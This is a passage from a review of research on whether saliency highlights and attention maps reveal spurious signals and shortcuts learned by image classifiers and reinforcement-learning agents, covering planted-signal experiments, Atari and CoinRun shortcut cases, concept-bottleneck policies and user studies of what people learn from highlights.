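A network may ignore a planted signal if it can find the right answer another way. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevented this by making the original content useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and kept each label with probability r, otherwise switching it to the other species. A classifier that uses only the original content can then be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time on average, which is no better than chance when r = 0.5.

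They then altered the images with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of an area. A classifier that is right more than 95% of the time must be relying almost entirely on that alteration. A faithful highlight should therefore put nearly all its importance in the region F where the alteration can occur:

share(F) = Σ |s_i| over the pixels in F / Σ |s_i| over all pixels

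where s_i is the score of pixel i. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of them were more than 95% accurate. None of the five highlighting methods consistently came close to a share of 1. SHAP, which scores each part of an image by its average effect in many combinations with other parts, did best at 69%. The altered regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%.

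The methods often did better when a watermark was present than when it was absent. A classifier can use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other label, but the highlight then has to mark a place where nothing is visible. For most combinations of method and alteration, the share also did not clearly increase as the classifier became more accurate during training, although the classifier's reliance on the alteration must have grown.

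Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a dry run before inspecting a real model, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that their method highlights it. This would also work for agents. The hint-pixel experiment was such a dry run for one perturbation method, although the agent could still use the rest of the screen.

### False alarms

A highlight can also mark a signal that the model does not rely on. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by comparing the normal model's maps for images with a tag to the ideal map for a spurious model. For the hand X-rays, the normal model's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for the spurious model's maps. In the dog-breed task, plain gradient maps of the normal model matched the ideal map better than those of the spurious model (0.76 against 0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily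 have rejected a model that did not rely on it.

Part of this similarity may come from the measure, because the ideal map is black except at the tag, so any mostly dark map will resemble it to some extent. But other researchers found the same problem in different ways. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared pairs of models and pairs of images with known differences, and found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features.

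Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested false alarms most directly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the "confounded" version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the "balanced" version, it appeared on half of each, so it could not help distinguish them. The third version had no watermarks.

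The networks trained on the confounded version used the watermark. When shown a dog and a cat from similar photographs, they ranked the dog as more dog-like 92% of the time. This rate fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks trained on the balanced version did so about 89% of the time in both tests.

Clark and colleagues then measured how strongly five highlighting methods marked the watermark:

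relative importance = average importance in the watermarked area / average importance in the whole image

Relative importance was about 2 when the test photograph had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, whether the network had learned from the confounded or the balanced version. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in relative importance, while the training version explained only 2% to 3%. Networks that had never encountered a watermark in training marked it even more strongly than the others. A simple edge filter, which does not use the network, produced a similar pattern.

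Brightness seems to be one cause. Integrated Gradients multiplies its gradients by the difference between each pixel and a baseline, usually black, so bright pixels tend to get higher scores. When Clark and colleagues reversed the numbers that encode light and dark, the photographs looked the same and the networks were just as accurate. But three of the five methods now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. For one of the three, Integrated Gradients, this happened only with networks trained with watermarks.

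They conclude that the maps mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the image, not what the network has learned. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a shortcut, but some highlights on watermarks may still have been faithful. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse when the test photographs had them, so the watermarks evidently affected their answers. A faithful map should mark a watermark that affects the answer, even if the network never learned to use it as a shortcut.

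Clark and colleagues suggest that the same effect may explain some apparent successes in Atari games, where the important objects contrast sharply with a plain background. The ball in Pong may be highlighted partly because it is a bright square on a dark screen.

The hint-pixel experiment provides some evidence that this explanation does not apply to the method of Greydanus and colleagues. Their control agents also had hint pixels, but with random values, which corresponds to the balanced version of the photographs. If the highlights had marked whatever stood out, the two kinds of agent would have had similar maps. The method measures how much the agent's output changes when part of the image is blurred, so blurring a place the agent has learned to ignore should have little effect. However, the comparison was only visual, and Clark and colleagues did not test a method that blurs or covers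 parts of the image.

### Agents and attention maps

Other experiments with agents have also used planted signals, but not to test whether people can find them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) drew a symbol for the previous action onto Atari frames, so that an agent could learn to repeat that action instead of responding to the game, and measured the effect on reward. *GABRIL* (2025) used a similar set-up to test a training method based on human gaze, and showed maps of a network layer's activity as illustrations. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested people, but asked them which of four goals an agent had been trained for.

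The closest recent experiment is by Beylier and colleagues, who modified Pong by adding a second ball that earned the agent no reward. They summed the importance of each object's pixels for 50 agents and found that the agents gave the useless ball some importance. They then gave 20 agents 100 trials each, in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher importance, but they sometimes chose the useless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this.

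The highlights revealed a bad habit that also appeared in the agents' behaviour. Comparing agents on the same images reduces the problem that Clark and colleagues describe, because a bright object stands out equally for every agent. But the second ball was a distraction rather than a spurious signal, because it did not predict the right action. Beylier and colleagues also knew which object to measure and did not test whether other people would notice it.

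No published study since the survey of 31 students appears to have tested whether people can find a planted signal in an agent. None appears ever to have tested this with an agent's attention maps. The claim that these maps leave people unaware of spurious signals is therefore an inference from other methods and models.

The most relevant evidence on attention comes from Zhou and colleagues' test of a text classifier. They randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifier was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have relied on these words. Yet it gave them only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%. A person looking at the attention weights would have little reason to suspect these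 words.

The likely cause is a recurrent layer before the attention layer. This layer can pass information about an "a" to neighbouring words, much as the one in Mott's agent can pass information between cells. The text result does not show how often this happens on a game screen.

Zhou and colleagues got much better results with hard selection, in which one network selects a few words and another classifies the review from those words alone. Nearly all of these models selected the decisive words almost perfectly. They did worse when half of each review contained similar but uninformative words, because they sometimes selected those too. These results are encouraging for agents such as Tang's that discard everything outside the selected patches, although a signal could still influence the selection without being selected.

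Other built-in explanations have also revealed planted signals. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a chest X-ray classifier that produces a picture of what it has learned about each disease. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, and the text was clearly readable in the picture for that disease. Because the picture covers a whole class, a person can see the text without coming across an X-ray that contains it, though the researchers already knew what text to look for.

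Attention has also helped find a signal that nobody planted. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) examines a model that predicts lung cancer risk from chest scans. The researchers used the model's attention to choose regions, then measured how much each region contributed to the prediction. In one patient with no cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two symmetrical objects outside the body, which turned out to be electrodes attached to the chest for heart monitoring.

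## Shortcuts agents learned by themselves

Agents also learn to rely on spurious signals that nobody planted. Researchers have documented this in Pong, the platform game CoinRun and Sonic the Hedgehog, but they found the shortcut by using a highlight only in Sonic.

### Pong and the opponent's paddle

The opponent in Atari Pong follows the ball so closely that its paddle's height is a good indicator of the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* recorded both heights in every tenth frame over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996.

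The same paper presents importance maps for deep agents that had learned the game. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, as expected of a good player. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how it played, the agents did no better than random play.

An invisible paddle also makes the image unfamiliar, which might disrupt an agent's play even if the agent doesn't rely on the paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a cleaner test that kept the paddle visible. They changed the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The paddle's height then no longer indicates the ball's height when the agent needs to know it. The table shows average scores over 30 games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter.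 DQN is the type of agent that Mnih and colleagues introduced, and the others use different training algorithms.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so the PPO agent went from winning about 21 to 3 to losing about 21 to 6. The score of IMPALA, which also uses a different network, fell little or not at all. Agents therefore don't always learn the shortcut, and a high score in the ordinary game doesn't show that an agent has avoided it.

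The altered game is not harder for people. Blüml and colleagues had more than 120 people practise one of 15 Atari games and then play both the original and an altered version. On average, people did better in the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games, including Pong.

Blüml and colleagues write that maps marking all three objects mislead viewers into thinking that the agent takes everything relevant into account. The maps may still have been faithful, because the agents did use the opponent's paddle. But a viewer would be wrong to infer from a brightly marked ball that the agent could play using the ball alone.

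### Two inputs that always move together

A small linear policy shows why neither the score nor the agent's behaviour in training can reveal this shortcut. Let B be the height of the ball and E the height of the opponent's paddle, both in pixels. The agent moves its own paddle to the height

y = w_B · B + w_E · E

where w_B and w_E are the two weights it learns. Its paddle is 16 pixels high, so it returns the ball if y is within 8 pixels of B.

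If E always equals B in training, then y = (w_B + w_E) · B. The agent returns every ball as long as the two weights add up to 1, whatever their individual values. Now suppose the opponent stands still at 60 while the ball arrives at 100.

| w_B | w_E | Position in training, ball at 100 | Position with opponent at 60 | Distance from ball | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Return |
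| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 96 | 4 | Return |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 100 | 76 | 24 | Miss |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | Miss |

All four agents make the same moves and earn the same reward in training. Their behavior differs only in situations that separate the ball from the opponent's paddle.

Training does not favour the ball either. Suppose it reduces the squared error (y − B)² by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to the error's derivative with respect to that weight. The derivatives are 2(y − B)B for the ball's weight and 2(y − B)E for the opponent's. These are equal when E = B, so both weights always change by the same amount, and how much the finished agent relies on the opponent depends on the random starting weights. If the ball's weight starts at 0.1 and the opponent's at 0.3, they end at 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent fails the test.

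In the real game the opponent lags slightly behind the ball, but this may not stop an agent from relying on the opponent's position. If the lag is 5 pixels, an agent that only copies the opponent is 5 pixels off and still returns the ball.

A highlight can contain information that the score does not. The derivative of y is w_B with respect to the ball's height and w_E with respect to the opponent's, so an accurate gradient map would show how the weight is divided between them. The map measures the effect of changing one height while the other stays the same, a situation that never occurs in training. But an agent with w_B = 0.9 and w_E = 0.1 and an agent with w_B = 0.4 and w_E = 0.6 would both produce maps that mark both objects. A viewer would have to judge from the brightness that the first agent will cope without the opponent and the second will not. Real networks are also nonlinear, so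 their response to a small change may be a poor guide to their response to a large one.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found a similar limit with networks that had learned to predict the reward in Atari games. Highlights predicted which changes to the game would affect a network's output, but not whether an agent trained on that output would still learn the right behaviour in the changed game.

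Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) describe the general form of the problem in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent receives two versions of the same situation. One looks the same in every level of a game, like the player's figure, and the other changes between levels, like the background. With a single training level, a linear policy can put any weight α on the first version and 1 − α on the second and still act perfectly. Only the policy that puts no weight on the second version is best across all levels. For a simplified one-step task, they prove that gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the harmful weight on the second version.

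In the experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew as the second version became larger. A detailed background may therefore give an agent more chances to learn a shortcut.

### The timer in Sonic the Hedgehog

Song and colleagues also found the problem in a real game. In Sonic the Hedgehog, a character runs through a level from left to right, and the agent's reward depends on how far it gets. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Maps made with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, and clouds and textures in the background.

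As the character advances, the clouds move backwards across the screen and the timer changes. An agent that plays the level the same way every time can use the timer to work out where it is. These cues don't help in a new level, where the obstacles are in different places.

Two experiments supported the suspicion. An agent that received only the scoreboard reached the training target of 5,000 points, so the scoreboard contains enough information to get through the training levels. An agent that receives the full image might not use that information, so Song and colleagues also trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between training runs.

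The highlight worked well here because no sensible player would use a timer to decide when to jump. But the gain was modest, at about 10%. The black rectangle left the clouds and textures in place, and agents may have used those instead.

### The end of the level in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is its only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

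An agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of the agent's value estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and sometimes highlighted enemies and buzzsaws too. From the maps alone, they could conclude only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might matter as well. They then compared the value estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any point.

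Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent aims for the wall, as the maps might suggest, by letting it pass through. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept running right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. Its actions evidently followed a simpler rule, to keep moving right. The maps had shown what mattered for the value estimate, but that estimate was a poor guide to the agent's actions.

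More varied training largely prevented the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to miss it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level found it anywhere in new levels. In both cases, someone had to know that the coin's position needed to vary.

### Three ways a shortcut can stay hidden

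A highlight may miss a signal that the agent uses. This probably happened with Shi and colleagues' Duckietown agent, which usually drove better when a mask removed the unmarked background.

Even if the highlight marks the signal a shortcut relies on, a person may find the highlight sensible. The opponent's paddle in Pong is the clearest example, because a good player watches it too.

Finally, the agent may rely on something that isn't a place in the image and so can't be highlighted, such as the rule "keep moving right" in CoinRun. Colour is another example, because a highlight marks an object without showing which of its properties matters. When Blüml and colleagues coloured the player's figure red in Boxing, the PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1. When they coloured the paddle and ball red in Breakout, it fell from 391 to 4. A highlight on these objects in the original games would have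 been faithful and plausible, but it would not have shown that the agent depended on their colour.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested whether it followed colour or shape by offering it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, a highlight on the yellow line would have looked the same whether the agent had learned to look for yellow things or for lines.

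In Freeway, the agent has to get a chicken across a busy road. When Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars, which should make crossing trivial, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0 and the PPO agent's from 31 to about 8, while the IMPALA agent crossed as well as before. The DQN and PPO agents may have learned to set off when the cars moved in a certain way, though the experiment does not establish this. A highlight could mark the cars but not the rhythm of their movement.

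An agent may also depend on something being present, which becomes clear only when it is removed. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo can earn points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and climbing to her baby. Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, which left the way to the baby safe. The PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Some of this loss was unavoidable because there were no monkeys left to punch, but the agent did not collect the fruit or reach the baby either. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that punching monkeys earns more than climbing does, which partly explains the agent's behavior. Someone who saw a monkey highlighted would have thought the agent was being sensibly cautious.

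Song and colleagues point out that when a game always unfolds in the same way, an agent can exploit this and avoid using what is on the screen. The agent can follow a memorised sequence instead, and no highlight on the image can show that it is doing so.

A drop in score is evidence of a shortcut only if the altered game is no harder than the original. In Bank Heist, Blüml and colleagues added police cars that constantly chase the player, and all five agents they tested scored 0. People also did slightly worse, so the agents may have failed because they lacked a skill that the original game did not require.

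### Following importance through training

Beylier and colleagues use highlights to decide what to change. They call their measure an attention profile, but they compute it from importance maps, not from an attention layer. The profile gives each object o a single number:

h(o) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · R_o,k(x)

The sums run over N = 50 images x and over the neurons k in the last inner layer that account for at least 90% of the output. R_k is how much neuron k contributes to the output, and R_o,k is how much of that neuron's activity comes from the object's pixels. For example, if two neurons contribute 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball accounts for 0.5 of the first and 0.25 of the second, the ball gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

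Beylier and colleagues recompute the profile throughout training on the same images, so any change in it comes from the agent. In Breakout, all four algorithms first shifted importance from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents shifted importance back to the bricks, while the A2C and PPO agents did not. QR-DQN ended with about the same score as A2C and PPO, so its dependence on the bricks was visible in the profile but not in the score. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, QR-DQN failed.

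The effect of recolouring the bricks seems to depend on the details. When Blüml and colleagues coloured all the bricks red, their DQN agent scored 144, compared with 123 in the original game. Both results can be right, because the agents and probably the colours were different. But a warning that an agent relies on the bricks is not enough to predict which changes to them will harm it.

The method can also be applied to inputs other than images. Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated arm with 26 muscles to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The agent received both a camera image and readings from the arm, such as joint angles, and gave more importance to the readings. The buttons were always in the same places, so the agent could find them from its arm's position without looking. Agents trained with buttons that moved by up to 10 centimetres gave significantly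 more importance to the sight of the buttons.

This fits the idea that the first agents had learned a shortcut. However, the comparison was between agents trained in different conditions, and those trained with moving buttons scored far worse (an average of −4.5, against 76.4). A more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones.

To use this method, someone has to list the objects in advance and label their pixels in images where all of them are present and none overlap. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that a list of objects may obscure distances and velocities. The profile also does not show whether an object's importance is justified. In their own version of Pong, importance shifted during training from the displayed scores to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle. This shift would fit either an agent learning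 the game properly or one that partly relies on the opponent to find the ball.

### Searching for states where a feature misleads the agent

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, replace the highlight with an automated search for situations in which a shortcut fails. Their agents receive a short list of named features, such as a position or the colour of a traffic light, instead of an image. The method has four steps:

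1. It finds critical states, where the value estimate is higher than in any state the agent can reach in one step. These are often moments just before a large reward.
2. It trains a set of comparison policies, each of which has access to only some of the features.
3. In each critical state, it sets one feature to a new value and leaves the others alone. It keeps only the resulting states that hardly ever occurred in normal play.
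4. It runs the original policy and the comparison policies from these states for a few steps. If the original fails and a comparison policy does much better, it flags the critical state.

The comparison policies help distinguish a shortcut from a task that has become too hard. If every policy fails, the change may have made the task impossible. If a policy without a particular feature succeeds, the original policy probably failed because it relied on that feature.

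In one test, an agent drove a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. It received the destination directly, along with a description of the passenger that usually revealed the destination too. Gajcin and Dusparic made the agent rely on the description by randomising the destination during training. The search found 16 critical states and flagged four of them, one for each destination, when the agent was dropping off the passenger. After they retrained the agent to ignore the description once the passenger was on board, the search flagged none.

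In another test, the agent had learned to follow the car in front and ignore the traffic light. The search flagged one of two critical states, in which the light was red but the car in front drove on. Again, it flagged none after retraining.

Gajcin and Dusparic created these agents' shortcuts on purpose. The method also requires someone to name the features in advance, be able to set each one separately, and choose which combinations to test. The tests used only four of the 32 possible combinations of the taxi's five features, and three of the 64 for the traffic task's six. The researchers also had to examine the flagged situations by hand to decide which features the agent should ignore and where.

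The search would work on the Pong example if a program could supply the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. It would move the opponent's paddle while leaving the ball in place, and a policy without access to the opponent would then outperform the original. With raw images, the search would first need a way to extract such features from the pixels.

### Policies that act on named concepts

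*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* builds such features into the agent. A program lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers alone, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree that a person can read.

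The researchers discovered the Pong shortcut from the tree, which based the agent's move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. That prompted them to look at how the opponent moves. They suggest that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. The tree showed what the agent was using the paddle for, which a highlight on the paddle would not.

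However, the tree describes the new agent, not the deep agents that already existed. Finding the same weakness in those agents still required hiding the opponent.

To correct the new agent, the researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects and trained it again. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before the change and 16.4 for a deep agent trained on the same number of frames, so the shortcut was not necessary for a high score. The retrained agent could also play against an invisible opponent. Without the opponent in its list, it could not aim away from it, but it won with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching.

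Across nine Atari games, agents of this type scored about as well as deep agents or better. They need a reliable way to detect objects, a suitable set of relations, and a person who knows which concepts are irrelevant. In these experiments, the program read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. When the researchers added position errors and made 5% of detections fail, agents that used a neural network instead of a tree did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. The design also has difficulty with information that doesn't belong to an object, such as the maze layout in Ms. Pacman.

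Blüml and colleagues tested these agents on their 15 altered games. Colour changes hardly affected the agents, and in nine games they lost less than 30% of their performance. They lost more in the others, mostly when the course of the game changed. Named concepts make a shortcut easier to read and remove, but an agent that uses them can still learn a shortcut, as the Pong agent did before the researchers removed the opponent.

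## What people learn about an agent from highlights

Researchers who find a shortcut usually know the agent well and can run further tests, unlike most people who rely on an agent. Several studies therefore measure what people learn from highlights about ordinary agents, in which nobody has planted a signal. Participants predict the agent's next action, describe its strategy, identify its goal or choose the better of two agents.

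Asking people whether a highlight looks right shows only whether they find it plausible, not what they learn about the agent from it. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), for example, participants looked at highlights from three video games and answered yes or no to whether each was reasonable and matched their own understanding.

### A strategy game with two kinds of explanation

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent control a tank and choose which of four objects on a map to attack. Before each of the agent's 14 decisions, they predicted the target. They then saw what the agent did, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

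One group got highlights, one got reward bars, one got both and one got neither. The reward bars split the action value into six parts, one for each type of reward c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

One bar might show the points the agent expects to gain from destroying enemy forts, and another the points it expects to lose from damage to friendly forts. To make the highlights, the researchers changed one property of one object at a time, such as turning an enemy into a friend or a large fort into a small one, and measured how much the value changed. Unlike most highlights, these showed which properties of an object mattered, because each property had its own map.

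Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four facts, each worth 25 points. One of these facts was that the agent tries to maximise its score. The shares of variation below are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Comparison | Variation in scores explained | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 12% | 0.005 |
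| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | 5% | 0.012 |
| Everyone with highlights against everyone without | 2% | 0.086 |

People who saw both explanations scored about 23 points higher than people who saw neither. People who saw only highlights did not score significantly higher than people who saw neither. Even the 2% is hard to interpret, because the group with both explanations could look at four rows of maps, while the group with only highlights had one.

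The agent also had a real fault. Because it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training, its value estimates still included large penalties, even for attacks on enemies. Only eight participants recognised this fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. Highlights may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 participants who mentioned this, 10 had seen highlights.

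The explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's next action. The group with highlights alone was the most accurate at five of the 14 decisions, but no group improved over time. At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. At one of these, some people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen, while a participant with neither correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

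### Highlights added to scenes from Pac-Man

A person inspecting an agent has to choose which moments to look at. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, separated the effect of that choice from the effect of the highlights. Huber's benchmark of perturbation methods is a different study.

They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the normal reward, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The researchers then showed 133 people, recruited online, short films of the agents. Each film contained five moments and the steps just before and after them. For half of the participants, the researchers picked moments at random from recorded play. For the other half, an algorithm picked varied moments with a high importance,

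I(s) = highest action value − second-highest action value

so it favoured situations in which the agent strongly preferred one action. Half of each group also saw highlights, made with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also chose which agent in each pair they would want to play for them, and earned a small bonus for picking the better player.

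| What participants saw | Average score for choosing objects | Correct choice of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with highlights | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with highlights | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing important moments clearly helped people identify the right objects. Highlights did not significantly improve performance on either task. Their largest apparent benefit came when people compared agents using random moments, where highlights raised the share of correct answers by 11 percentage points (p = 0.062). With important moments, highlights raised it by one point.

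Highlights may even have done harm. When Huber and colleagues added them to random moments, the score for choosing objects fell by half. They tested only for an improvement and report a p-value of 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.04. This is weak evidence, since it is one of several comparisons and nobody predicted it, but "no significant improvement" understates the result.

Participants also described each agent's strategy in their own words. Among participants who saw important moments, these descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with highlights and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). The difference came mainly from people who noticed that the agents used the area around Pac-Man. All three agents did this, so noticing it did not help people tell the agents' goals apart.

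Many participants seem to have ignored the highlights, since fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their choice of objects mentioned them. In pilot studies, an agent's highlights were spread across the screen because it had not yet learned what was important, but some people thought the agent was good because they took the spread as a sign that it considered more information. The 17 participants with more AI training did better at comparing agents when they saw highlights, but they were too few for a firm conclusion.

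### Guessing an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, the most direct recent test, reported a clear null result. Researchers trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people game images, each with an explanation, and asked which goal the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

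| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Film of what the agent did in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Highlight | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25%. The highlights came from SARFA, which best explained the choice of action in Huber's benchmark, so the result is not due to an obviously poor method.

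For every goal, the most common answer among people who saw highlights was wrong. When the Pac-Man agent was trying to lose a life, the most common answer, chosen 37 times out of 100, was that it was trying to eat dots. The highlights made a seriously faulty agent look normal to many people. The paper suggests that people and networks use different features for the same goal, so people who assume that an agent uses the features they would use infer the wrong goal.

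### Confidence and trust

A person who learns nothing from a highlight may still feel better informed. In the same experiment, people who saw highlights were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only 24% of those answers were correct. With the films, 60% of the very confident answers were correct. Confidence was therefore somewhat related to accuracy with films, but hardly at all with highlights.

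Reported trust is a poor guide to how well people do with other explanations too. In *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson found that people's trust in their own assessment of an agent did not directly correspond to how well they did.

In one study, however, explanations did not change how often people followed an assistant's advice. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer questions about short texts with advice from a virtual assistant. They compared seven kinds of explanation, including importance scores for parts of the text, with no explanation. The result may not apply to computed highlights for an agent that acts over time, because the researchers prepared the explanations themselves to make sure they were good, and the assistant only answered questions.

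For driving systems, the concern about trust rests more on argument than on experiments with drivers. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, warns that plausible but unfaithful attention weights could lead people to rely on a car too much or too little, but the size of this risk is unknown.

### Why the results differ

Mixed results are also common for image classifiers. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared highlights with no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition, 33 found no effect in at least one condition, and 14 found that highlights made people do worse. The choice of highlighting method made surprisingly little difference.

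Whether highlights helped depended more on the task. They usually helped people judge the classifier only where its answer was wrong, but when people had to judge the image themselves, highlights usually helped only where the classifier was right. In the second task, the highlight works as a hint, which can mislead people when the classifier is wrong.

This distinction helps explain the favourable result in *Explain Your Move*. Forty chess players solved 15 puzzles, some with highlights from a chess program. SARFA's highlights helped them most, while those made with Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused them by marking irrelevant pieces. The players used the highlights to find a good move, which they could do without understanding the program or noticing its faults.

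A highlight can show that an agent uses the area around Pac-Man, but people can see its goal only through a series of actions. This is probably why films of behaviour were much better at revealing goals.

Huber and colleagues suspect that moving highlights are harder to follow than still ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people who saw still images in the Ms. Pacman study did no better than chance. The 31 students who looked for hint pixels watched videos and mostly succeeded, but the signal they were looking for never moved.

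Those students could also compare a faulty agent with a sound one. Comparison works best when people see situations in which the agents behave differently. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an agent in a simple grid world and then judged whether the resulting update had improved it. Demonstrations chosen to show where the old and new agents differed helped people recognise harmful updates and made them less likely to assume that feedback always helps. The study did not use highlights, but the same method could select frames for comparing the two agents' highlights.

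It is less clear whether suspecting a fault helps. A suspicion gives a person something specific to look for, but in the 200-person study, a warning did not lead the people who saw highlights to reject the faulty classifier. A general warning may be too vague to help.

### How much a highlight could help at best

A disappointing result can mean that a highlight contained no useful information or that people failed to use it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to separate these. They start with a decision and ask how well an ideal reasoner, who knows all the relevant probabilities, would do with a piece of information V:

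R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

Here s is the true state of the world, a is the action the person takes, and u is the payoff. The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅), where R(∅) is the best average payoff without it. A user study measures how much people actually gain.

An explanation that can be computed from a model's input and output alone is provably useless to an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can still help real people, who may overlook something in the input.

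The proof has an important limit when the question is about the agent itself. Two Pong agents can make the same moves in every training frame even though only one relies on the opponent's paddle. A highlight also depends on the agent's weights, so it may help even an ideal reasoner tell the two agents apart when the frames and moves are the same.

Suppose one agent in five relies on a spurious signal. Approving a sound agent earns 1 point, approving a faulty one loses 3, and rejecting either earns 0. Without further information, the best choice is to approve every agent, for an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points.

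| How often the highlight marks the signal | Best decision | Average points | Value of the highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of faulty agents, 0% of sound ones | Reject if marked | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% of faulty agents, 20% of sound ones | Reject if marked | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 60% of faulty agents, 50% of sound ones | Approve all | 0.20 | 0 |

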